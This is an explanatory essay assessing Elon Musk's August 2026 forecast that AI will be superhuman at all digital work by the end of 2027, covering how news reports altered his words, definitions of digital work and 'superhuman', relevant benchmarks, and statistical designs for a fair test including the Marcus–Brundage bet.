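# Judging Elon Musk's forecast of superhuman AI at digital tasks by the end of 2027

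## What exactly did Musk predict?

At the end of August 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the artificial intelligence company xAI, forecast that AI would outdo people at everything digital by the end of 2027. He made the forecast in one sentence on X, the social network he owns, in reply to someone else's remark. He didn't specify any tasks, which people AI should be compared with, or a test. Newspapers from India to Argentina reported the forecast within days, often adding details that Musk had not written, so anyone checking it when the date arrives must first separate his words from theirs.

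### The post of 31 August

Musk made the forecast in a reply to Guillermo Rauch, the head of Vercel, which makes tools for building and hosting websites. Rauch had written that people were running out of things AI cannot do. Musk wrote that AI "will be able to do anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)", and that it would do so "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced the post two days later in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), showing its date, 31 August 2026, and 1.54 million views.

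That time is in UTC. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and this one decodes to 1:54:09 UTC, when it was still the evening of 30 August in the United States. On either date "next year" was 2027, so "the end of next year" means 31 December 2027, sixteen months after the post and a little under thirteen months from early December 2026.

Musk wrote "will be able to", which makes this a forecast about ability. If AI could keep the books of every firm in Europe better than accountants do by the last day of 2027, he would be right about accounting even if no firm had yet let AI do the work. He also wrote "anything", so taken literally, the forecast would be wrong if AI fell short on a single task. The only exception he allowed is work that shapes atoms, such as laying bricks. He did not explain exactly which work that exception covers, or whom AI must beat to count as superhuman.

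Musk also did not tie the forecast to any particular company, so a success by OpenAI or Google would count as much as one by xAI. He is hardly a neutral observer, though. Less than a week earlier, Landymore (2026) had reported in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* on his reasons for wanting his own company to build powerful AI before others do. In April 2024, Musk had forecast AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus regards the new post as little more than that forecast with a later date. On each occasion Marcus offered Musk a million-dollar bet, which would at least have obliged them to write down what counted as winning, but he got no answer.

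### What "AI" refers to

"AI" now mostly means models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. A model is a computer program that developers train on enormous amounts of text, code and images, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it gives useful outputs. By itself, a model takes an input, typically a question or an instruction, and returns an output, typically text.

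A good deal of digital work does not fit that pattern. Someone preparing a tax return has to find the right documents, copy figures across, notice that one is missing and write to ask for it. Developers build agents for this kind of work. An agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and works through many steps by itself. The model proposes an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. This may go on for hundreds of rounds, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. OpenClaw, an agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that became popular in early 2026, can manage a calendar, shop online, read files, write emails and send messages through WhatsApp, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's "do anything digital" has to include agents if it is to mean much, because tasks like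 filing a tax return require a model to act as well as explain.

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure how good a model or an agent is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. A simple programming benchmark might consist of 500 known bugs in real software, each with an automatic check of whether a fix works, and the score would be the share of bugs fixed. That score is good evidence of how well a system fixes those 500 bugs, but weaker evidence of how well it programs in general, because the benchmark's designers chose the bugs partly for being easy to check.

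The strongest AI systems of December 2026 can do some things that no person had managed. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) mention in passing, in the 30 November newsletter *Cybersecurity Monday*, that two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems have been solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these mathematical problems in 2000. One of the two solved problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was settled in November by a proof found with AI. AI systems also find flaws in commercial software that its makers had missed, and they handle much ordinary office work. Marcus complained in September that machines still make things up, which healthy people mostly do only by choice. A system may help to settle a problem open since 1859 and then invent a reference in a memo, and the word "anything" covers both tasks.

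### What the news reports added

Musk's reply to Rauch mentions none of the nine fields that many readers will have seen listed as part of his forecast: coding, research, writing, analysis, design, legal work, accounting, customer support and scientific modelling. The list appears in *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End*, a report published on the day of the post by the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. The newspaper gave its source as a summary of the exchange circulating on X, but it described these as the fields "Musk named", and the standfirst at the top of the article reports what "Musk said" without mentioning the summary.

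The list is a reasonable illustration of "anything digital", since people do most of the work in all nine fields on a computer. But it doesn't match the claim exactly. It leaves out other digital tasks, so AI could surpass people in all nine fields and the forecast could still fail on a tenth, such as editing feature films. It also names whole professions, which include work that isn't digital. A barrister cross-examines witnesses in a courtroom, and an auditor may have to walk round a warehouse and count the stock. The Free Press Journal described the claim as one about "entire professional categories", which fits the list, but Musk's post predicted superhuman performance only at the digital parts of those jobs.

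The same article that embellished Musk's forecast also weakened it. According to its opening sentence, AI is set to "match or exceed" human capability in "nearly every category" of digital work. Musk's own sentence was stronger, because it predicted superhuman AI at "anything" digital. A reader who used the newspaper's version could therefore judge his forecast correct on evidence that falls short of what he predicted.

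The mention of hacking comes from a separate post about Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Musk published it just under four minutes before he replied to Rauch, judging by the two posts' ID numbers. The Indian newspaper briefly describes it as being about a past remark by Page on AI's aptitude for hacking. *Elon Musk advirtió que la IA hackeará mejor que cualquier experto humano* (2026), from the Argentine business site iProUP, gives a fuller account, in which Musk recalled a warning Page had given him a decade ago about the moment when AI-assisted hacking would overtake human specialists. Both accounts are paraphrases, one of them in Spanish, so it would be unwise to rely on their exact wording.

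iProUP then ran the two posts together. In its headline Musk warns that AI will hack better than any human expert before the end of 2027, which takes the subject from the post about Page and the deadline from the reply to Rauch. The body of the article is less sure of the deadline. It puts the moment "less than three years" away in one sentence and gives security teams about sixteen months in the next, and only the second figure agrees with what Musk wrote to Rauch.

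Hacking was on people's minds that week, probably because the software company JFrog had published details a few days earlier of a flaw in Artifactory, a central store from which developers fetch ready-made pieces of code. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the industry's severity scale. OpenAI's models had also recently found nine "zero-day" flaws (flaws unknown to the maker) in the same product, according to the OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). This entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, which has an AI-written summary, lists Musk among those warning about AI that can find and exploit such flaws by itself. If he gave a warning, it was in the post about Page. His reply to Rauch is a plain forecast and doesn't indicate whether he looked forward to it coming true.

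Merging the two posts makes little difference to judging the forecast. In security testing, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. They work almost entirely through a computer, so security testing falls under "anything digital" regardless of what Page may have told Musk ten years ago. The parts done in person, such as talking one's way past a receptionist to reach a server room, fall outside the forecast because they aren't digital.

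### The restatement in September

A little over three weeks later, Musk made a similar forecast in different words, in reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher known for a benchmark made of abstract puzzles. In May 2021, Chollet had predicted that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site, lists physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and archaeology among Chollet's examples, and simulation and large collections of data as the causes of the change. When Chollet returned to the prediction in September 2026, he said the idea had met a good deal of resistance but was now "looking obvious by the day".

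Musk thought the timeline conservative. He wrote that AI "will beat all fields" and gave the date as "by the end of next year or maybe 2028, at the latest". The English wording comes from Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, whose headline again differs slightly, using "could master" where Musk wrote "will beat".

The two men were probably not talking about the same thing. Chollet had compared the sciences with companies such as Walmart and FedEx, which have come to depend heavily on software but still sell goods and deliver parcels. On that analogy, a biologist in the 2030s would still be a biologist, with computing at the centre of the job. Musk turned a prediction about how scientists will work into one about whether AI will surpass them. As Mehta points out, the meaning of "beating" a field is open to interpretation, and if it meant only that AI had become an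 essential tool across the sciences, the change would already be under way.

The September wording is broader than the August one. It drops the exception for shaping atoms, so "all fields", read literally, includes surgery and plumbing. Even if Musk meant only Chollet's sciences, an AI would need very capable robots to beat archaeologists and chemists at everything they do, including digging and handling chemicals. The date is also looser. "Maybe 2028, at the latest" adds up to a year, and the "maybe" leaves it unclear which of the two deadlines Musk would accept. He may have been less certain of 2027 than his flat August sentence suggests, since he mentioned a second year so soon after naming only one.

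Either forecast could come true without the other. If AI surpassed everyone at digital work by the end of 2027 but robots still could not fix a leaking pipe, the August forecast would be true, but the September one, read literally, would not be true yet. If AI instead surpassed everyone at both digital and physical work during 2028, the September forecast would be true because it has a later deadline, and the August one would be false.

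The August wording is the better one to judge. It has a single date and a rough boundary between the work it covers and the work it leaves out. It also came first, and a forecast commits its author to little if he can extend the deadline afterwards. If AI falls short on 31 December 2027 but reaches the predicted level the following summer, the forecast Musk gave Rauch will have failed, even though the one he gave Chollet may still have months left.

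## Which work counts as digital, and what would "superhuman" mean?

Musk limited his forecast with a remark about atoms, which is clear enough for most work. A task is digital if the worker can receive everything needed and deliver everything produced through a computer, without anyone having to make or move anything physical. Writing code, drafting a legal brief and laying out a magazine page are digital tasks, even if the page is later printed. Plumbing and surgery are not, because they require physically changing a pipe or a patient. As a rough check, a task is digital if a competent person abroad could do all of it with a laptop, a headset and a good connection.

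### Mixed cases

Many jobs are only partly digital. A chemist does digital work when she chooses the next experiment or analyses the results, but not when she handles the flasks. An AI could send instructions to a technician or a robot, but it would deserve credit only for the instructions, not the bench work. Management is also only partly digital, because it includes physical tasks like walking through a factory to find out why a machine keeps jamming as well as digital ones like setting a budget.

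The forecast also covers sales calls and video lessons. They don't look like computer work, but voices and faces pass through a computer as easily as text does. If the forecast is right, by the end of 2027 AI will be better than people at persuading a reluctant buyer by phone and at keeping a class of bored teenagers attentive over video. It won't have to do either in person.

A court hearing by video is digital, unlike one in a courtroom, but the rules may still let only a qualified human speak. Such rules limit who may do a task, even if an AI could do it better. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers on behalf of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI. They told respondents to ignore any aspect of work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror. It seems fair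 to apply the same exception, and no broader one, to Musk's forecast. If a customer hangs up on every artificial voice, that shows little about how well AI sells, but if she hangs up because the voice misunderstood her question, the AI has failed at a digital task.

### How much work is digital?

The best-known approximate count of digital jobs is of those people can do from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020) produced it in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, using US government surveys of what each occupation involves. They excluded an occupation if, for example, its workers were outdoors every day or operating vehicles was a very important part of the job. The remaining occupations made up 37% of American jobs and, assuming equal hours, earned 46% of wages. Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound because they removed only jobs with an obvious obstacle.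 When they classified the occupations by hand instead, they got 32%. *Who and how many can work from home?* estimates a similar share for Norway, about 38%, though with bounds as wide as 24% and 51%.

The share of jobs that people could do at home differs greatly between kinds of work. The table gives this share for some of the main job groups, by each of Dingel and Neiman's methods.

| Group of occupations | From surveys | By hand |
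|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 100% | 100% |
| Education, training and library | 98% | 85% |
| Legal | 97% | 84% |
| Management | 87% | 84% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 76% | 57% |
| Life, physical and social science | 54% | 36% |
| Sales | 28% | 21% |
| Construction and extraction | 0% | 0% |

Based on the survey answers, Dingel and Neiman classed nearly all teachers as able to work from home, which they thought sensible because so many schools were then teaching remotely. If they had classed schoolteaching as in-person work, their total of 37% would have fallen by about six percentage points. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, takes the more usual view and rates teachers as less exposed to AI than fully remote workers, because a model can't manage a classroom.

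Musk's forecast is about tasks, however, and a job consists of many tasks. The research group Epoch AI classified tasks, defining remote work as work that people can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Its analyst had a language model label every task in the US government's database of occupations. About 34% of the tasks were labeled remote, but only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. Despite the similar figures, this is in some tension with Dingel and Neiman's 37% of jobs, because the remote tasks are spread over many jobs and far fewer jobs are remote throughout. The analyst tentatively suggests that the pandemic lowered people's standards for what they could adequately do at a distance.

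If Musk's forecast were entirely correct, AI would surpass people at about a third of the tasks in that database, but nearly nine in ten occupations would still have at least one important task that the forecast doesn't cover. Even specialists struggle to make consistent forecasts about tasks and jobs. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could outperform people at every task, and others when machines could do so in every occupation. The typical date for occupations was about 70 years later, even though occupations consist of tasks. The researchers suspected that the wording of the questions had affected the answers, but they couldn't fully explain the gap.

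People who build AI tests tend to define digital work more narrowly than Musk did. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations. It counts an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks are, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. It leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, communication between people or a great deal of tacit knowledge (what experienced workers know but haven't written down). Some of that excluded work, such as negotiating a contract by email or knowing which client will panic at a late invoice, doesn't involve shaping atoms, so an AI could win every comparison in GDPval and still fall short of "anything digital".

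### Why nobody argues about chess

Nobody seriously disputes that computers play chess at a superhuman level. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games, and later programs left even the strongest players without a realistic hope of winning a match. Direct play settled the question because both sides followed the same rules and had limited time to think, and nobody had to judge the quality of the moves to decide who won. Kasparov was also the best player in the world, so a machine that could reliably beat him could presumably beat everyone else.

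One match was still weak evidence. In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) place Deep Blue one step below the top of their scale and the later programs AlphaZero and Stockfish at the top. They call their placements approximate, but this ranking is easy to defend, because a one-point margin over six games doesn't establish that the winner is better than every human, whereas years of lopsided results do.

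Most digital work has no opponent and no end point that settles who won. Two barristers can write good briefs for the same client without there being a clear winner. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence (2022)* argues in game-theoretic terms that the meaning of "superhuman" isn't always clear when one player's gain is not the other's loss. Its definition requires AI to beat people in at least one game and lose to them in none, with human experts confirming that its play is never below average. An AI could meet that definition by winning at chess and drawing at everything else, which is well short of what Musk predicted.

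Researchers have also claimed superhuman performance too early. For some years they reported "superhuman" scores on benchmarks of language understanding, until *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU? (2023)* found that many of the comparisons were unfair to people. The paper concluded that the evidence couldn't establish whether the models' performance was superhuman. Those models are long out of date, but a high score can still mislead if the humans in the comparison had worse instructions or less reason to try.

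### Which people does AI have to beat?

Morris and colleagues give the plainest definition of "superhuman". They compare an AI system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out people who can't write English. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms all skilled adults. On this scale, an AI that wrote better contracts than 95% of commercial lawyers would be Expert, two levels below Superhuman.

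Other frameworks set a lower bar because they are meant to measure general mental ability. *A Definition of AGI (2025)* uses a well-educated adult as its standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults. Neither comparison would be a good test of Musk's forecast, because most adults have never drafted a lease or valued a bond, so outperforming them at such tasks would prove very little.

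*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, sets the highest bar. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had spent ten years on a single problem, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. Such a group is roughly equivalent to a whole research field or a large corporation. Musk's post doesn't commit him to that much. But the best human performance on some digital tasks is a team's, because no individual could make a modern operating system or an animated feature film. An AI that could outdo any single animator but not a good studio would not be superhuman at making films.

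### Better in what respect?

AI can be much faster and cheaper than people but do worse work. A model can translate a long contract in seconds for very little money, but if a human translator's version is more accurate, few clients would call the machine's version superhuman. Quality has to come first in judging the forecast, because on speed alone it would have been largely true before Musk made it. Speed counts where it is part of doing the job well, as in answering a caller or stopping a network attack. Musk wrote nothing about cost, so an AI that did better work than a professional at a higher price would still count in his favour.

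One success can be enough if people can easily recognise it. An AI could fail a hundred times to prove the Riemann hypothesis before succeeding, and the failures wouldn't matter, because mathematicians can check which attempt succeeded. But payroll has to be right every month, so an AI that ran it flawlessly from January to November and paid everyone twice in December would be worse than a careful clerk. Most paid work is more like payroll, because the client can't easily tell good results from bad ones. For such work, "superhuman" should mean better on an ordinary attempt, with no more serious errors than a good professional makes.

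The comparison also depends on what tools the human may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open and suspect that the answer varies with the task. For example, they would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. Genewein and colleagues point out that, without a limit on tools, people could match any superintelligence by building it and asking it for the answer. They therefore allow their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. They also consider a much harder standard, under which AI would have to be so capable that adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference.

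"Superhuman" plainly means better than a human, which suggests comparing AI with a professional who has a search engine and a spreadsheet but no AI model. A harder standard, beating a professional who also uses AI, matters more to anyone worried about a job. An editor who can improve on what AI writes alone still has a marketable skill, even if AI writes better than she does without it. Either comparison means little unless the AI works without help, because a person who chooses the approach and throws away the bad drafts deserves some of the credit.

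### How forecasters have defined their milestones

Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is broader than Musk's forecast because it includes physical tasks, and stricter because the machines must also be cheaper. It doesn't specify which human workers, so respondents could have been giving dates for different events, depending on whether they pictured an average bookkeeper or the best in the country.

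The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is more exact. It forecasts how AI might automate AI research, and its milestones compare AI with the staff of a company trying to build AGI. A "superhuman coder" is an AI as productive as that company's coders would be if each were as good as the best of them, worked 30 times faster and came in 30 copies. A firm with 100 coders would in effect have 3,000, each as good as its best and doing a month's work in a day. Most of this definition concerns speed and number, and in quality the AI only has to match the firm's best coder.

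The group's "superhuman AI researcher" must automate all of the coding and also match the top human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and learning from experiments. Here too, "superhuman" describes an AI that only equals the best individual human. The group has since shifted its focus to a simpler milestone, the "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project described it as the point where the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI.

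The group's nearest equivalent to Musk's forecast is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, such an AI would have to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Superintelligence comes later, when the gap between AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Musk's forecast falls somewhere between the two, because "superhuman" means better than humans, not just as good, but he didn't say by how much.

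### "Anything", "AI" and "will be able to"

If "anything" is taken literally, a single failure would refute the forecast, but no list of successes could prove it, because people keep inventing tasks. Morris and colleagues accept the same imbalance in their own scale, where a critic can show that a system has not reached a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. They still expect the pass mark on a real test to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people also have gaps in what they can do.

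A fair comparison gives the AI and the human the same information. An AI can't write down what someone had for breakfast in 1994, but neither can another person who wasn't told, so that failure shouldn't count against the AI. The rule is harder to apply to an office manager who has spent twenty years learning whom to call when a shipment is late. She has more information than the AI, but acquiring it on the job is also a digital skill, at least when she learns through calls and messages. An AI that couldn't learn the same things from those calls and messages would fall short of superhuman.

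By "AI", Musk could have meant a single system or all existing systems together. Marcus never got his bet with Musk, but in December 2024 he agreed one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on what AI could do by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they ruled out using ten completely separate systems for their ten tasks but allowed some tailoring to each. They wanted evidence of general intelligence, which Musk's wording doesn't require. If one program were best at chess and another at contracts, AI would still be able to do both. Agents make the distinction less important, because an agent asked to play chess can run a chess program.

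A system that a company had built but not released would also count, though outsiders would have trouble checking it. "Will be able to" is more naturally read as requiring the ability to exist by the date, apart from modest work to set a system up for a particular task. Grace and colleagues used a looser definition for the individual tasks in their survey, calling a task feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. On that definition, Musk could be right at the end of 2027 because of software that didn't exist until late 2028.

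The same phrase makes Musk's forecast about capability rather than deployment, the actual use of AI in work, so low use can't refute it. Morris and colleagues advise judging AI by capability because law, ethics and custom can all keep a capable system out of use. Patwardhan and colleagues add that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, which makes adoption a late sign of what a technology can do. AI use at work is uneven, with at least a fifth of workers using it on more than 40% of job tasks and at least half using it on fewer than 3%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

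Heavy use of AI wouldn't prove Musk right either. A common measure of AI's theoretical reach, which Anthropic draws on, is whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A solicitor who drafts twice as fast with AI's help may still be a better lawyer than the AI. Systems can also perform worse in practice than in theory. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in theory but perhaps only "Competent" in most people's hands, because getting its best work took unusual skill. An ability that only a system's developers can bring out is a weak basis for calling the forecast true.

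### The strict reading and the broad reading

These choices leave two reasonable ways to read the forecast. On the strict reading, AI must beat the best person or team, whichever is better, at every digital task. On the broad reading, it must beat typical professionals at nearly all digital work.

The best argument for the strict reading is Musk's own wording. He chose "anything" and "superhuman", and he evidently thought about exceptions, because he put one in brackets, for work that shapes atoms. He could also have exempted great novels or the hardest one per cent of legal cases, but he didn't. The strict reading also matches the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale and the way people use the word about chess, where a program that beat most club players but lost to grandmasters would not be called superhuman. It also prevents the forecast from being quietly softened, as the Free Press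 Journal did on the first day by writing "nearly every category".

Common sense supports the broad reading. Musk was answering a passing remark on social media, and people who say in conversation that somebody can cook anything don't mean every dish without exception. If AI did almost all digital work better than the people who now do it for a living, it would be unreasonable to call the forecast a failure because of a few obscure tasks. A typical professional is also the person most clients would otherwise hire. Finally, no human is good at tax advice, radiography, translation and games programming all at once, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

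Even the broad reading of "superhuman" requires AI to outperform humans. GDPval's best-known figure combines wins, where graders preferred the AI's work to the professional's, with ties, where they thought the two equally good. A system could therefore score highly through ties alone without being superhuman on either reading.

If the forecast comes true on the strict reading, it also comes true on the broad one, because an AI that beats the best people at everything also beats typical people at nearly everything. But it could come true on the broad reading alone if, by December 2027, AI keeps better accounts than almost any accountant and writes better software than almost any programmer, while the best film editors and trial lawyers still do their digital work better than AI does.

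## How could the claim be turned into a fair test?

A fair test needs what forecasters call resolution criteria, which are rules that say what evidence would make a forecast true or false, and both sides must accept them before they know the result. Musk gave a deadline but no other criteria. In 2025, according to *AI #139*, Marcus offered him a bet at 10 to 1, for up to a million dollars, and was willing to use Musk's own definition. Most people who bet on AI have the same trouble with definitions. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten was ready to stake $1,000 against $1 that AI would not replace 90% of knowledge workers by 2027, but first wanted to know what counted as knowledge work, what counted as replacing someone, and whether to count individual jobs or types of job.

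### What the rules must settle

The task list matters most, because whoever writes it can largely decide the result. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra scored ten forecasts she had made in January about what AI would do that year. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she notes that this also makes them easier for AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of benchmarks, including GDPval, and compares relying on them to searching under a streetlight. A list compiled for another purpose, such as the US government's database of occupations, would be safer. The nine fields in the Free Press Journal are too few and too broad for a fair test.

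The rules should also leave out tasks that people already do perfectly. No AI can beat a careful person at adding two and two, and the forecast shouldn't fail because of that.

Whether an AI counts as superhuman can depend on which people it is compared with. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, typical people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, but at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. An AI that scored 80% would beat the average person and still fail at puzzles that some people can do. The broad reading of Musk's forecast calls for comparing AI with typical professionals, and the strict reading with the best person or team.

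The test needs a budget because almost any system does better with more computing power and more help from engineers. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) allows $100,000 of computing for each paper in a question about AI writing first-rate number theory. Musk didn't mention cost, so the limit should be generous, but without one a developer could spend months building a system for a single task and then claim that AI "can do" it.

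Ren and Khoja's question about AI making a full-length film requires only that the system be confirmed to exist, while their question about mathematical research requires the AI to be publicly available. The first rule better suits Musk's phrase "will be able to". The developer should also have to let independent judges run the system, because a company's claim to have a better unreleased system isn't evidence. The other conditions could sensibly follow Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, which counts any system that works "within realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the people in the comparison.

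### Testing the strict reading with counterexamples

This test doesn't need a representative sample of tasks, because one well-documented human win would refute the strict reading. The organisers can invite anyone to name a digital task that some person or team still does better than any AI, and then test the most promising suggestions.

Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts mostly with play money, has hosted a small version of such a test. The AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted that before 2026 AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. In Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, the question's creator asked users for counterexamples and promised to judge them as fairly as possible. The question was resolved against Ngo's prediction on 17 January 2026. Musk's forecast has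 no ten-minute limit, so challengers would have far more tasks to choose from.

A challenger could win by luck. If she and the AI were equally good, she would win five comparisons in a row about 3% of the time, so about 31 out of 1,000 such challengers would do it. Anyone who wins the first round should therefore have to win again on new examples of the same task, after the AI's developers have had a chance to prepare.

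The harder people have looked for a counterexample without finding one, the stronger the evidence for the claim. For an AI that referees chess from video, Ren and Khoja require that testers, or the public, first get ample opportunity to find games it misjudges. A large cash prize would help by giving people more reason to search.

### Testing the broad reading with a random sample

The broad reading allows some failures, so counterexamples can't settle it. A fair test would estimate the share of digital work at which AI still fails to beat typical professionals. The organisers would draw task types at random from a long list of digital tasks and compare the AI's work with professionals' work on each. A tie would count as a loss for the AI, since "superhuman" means better than human.

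Suppose AI loses on a share *p* of all task types. The chance that it wins on every type in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does win on all of them, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, since any larger *p* would make it even lower. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty wins out of thirty are therefore compatible with AI losing on about one task type in ten. It takes about 300 wins without a loss to claim with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%.

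A few losses raise the bound quickly. The table gives the 95% upper bound for a sample of 300 and the sample size needed to bring the bound back below 1%.

| Losses in the sample | Upper bound with 300 task types | Task types needed for a bound below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,049 |

The organisers could take "nearly all" to mean at least 95% of task types instead of 99%. A sample of 300 could then contain up to eight losses and still support the forecast. With 22 or more, they could reject it with the same confidence. Anything from nine to 21 would be inconclusive, and they should decide in advance whether to respond by drawing a larger sample.

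The arithmetic assumes that every result is right, which is optimistic. If judges wrongly marked the AI down on 1% of task types, a flawless AI would lose about three times in 300. The bound also applies only to the list that the sample came from, and it weights all task types equally, so checking a knitting pattern counts as much as answering customers' calls. Drawing tasks in proportion to the hours people spend on them would be closer to what most readers understand by "nearly all digital work".

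Each task type also needs several examples, because success on one may be weak evidence of success on the rest. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at 3 to 1, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. He conceded in early August 2026, after OpenAI announced a batch of new results. In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt said he had imagined that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, which was "definitely not true". The high-quality work AI was doing at the time covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

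### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

The bet that Marcus and Brundage agreed on 30 December 2024 is the nearest thing to a ready-made test, and it falls due on the same day as Musk's forecast. Marcus and Brundage chose ten tasks and left out anything physical, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
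2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
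6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count.
7. Write books, both fiction and non-fiction, of Pulitzer Prize calibre.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar calibre.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize calibre.
10. Turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software can check.

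Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do four of the ten tasks, that two require expert ability, and that four would push the limits of the most proficient people. AI must do tasks 7, 8 and 9 with little or no human involvement.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their stakes even if they win. At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking on money alone. They noted that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and don't indicate Marcus's.

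The outcome is decided by a panel of judges that both men must agree on. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They assess whether each task was technically feasible at modest cost, so AI can pass a task that nobody has tried. The suggested allowance is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. That is workable for ten tasks, but a random sample of 300 would require $300 million and nearly 60 years of one person's work, so the broad test would need a much smaller allowance per task.

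Marcus and Brundage later softened the mathematics task after Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. The task had covered "any proof", which was a harsh demand because published proofs rely on earlier results, many of which don't yet exist in a form that software can check. The AI now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into that form and get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in the formal libraries, or that the AI can trace back to them by reading a limited number of extra pages. The limit had not yet been announced.

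On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He repeated the point in a note on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, writing that no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks as far as he knew, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress. Gleem, who quotes and links to the note in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, thought that most people would find even the first four tasks harder than Marcus expects. Brundage doesn't seem to have published a count of his own.

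Marcus's count is weak evidence. He has a stake in the result, the panel has not ruled, and he published no trials of the tasks with it. The count may be low partly because nobody has spent a million dollars and ten weeks getting an AI to write obituaries. Cotra had the same difficulty with her forecast that an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party. AI seemed able to do each part, but she found no documented case, so she marked the forecast unclear. The ninth task is also open to argument, because the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as a science and whether results like those OpenAI announced in August are paradigm-shifting.

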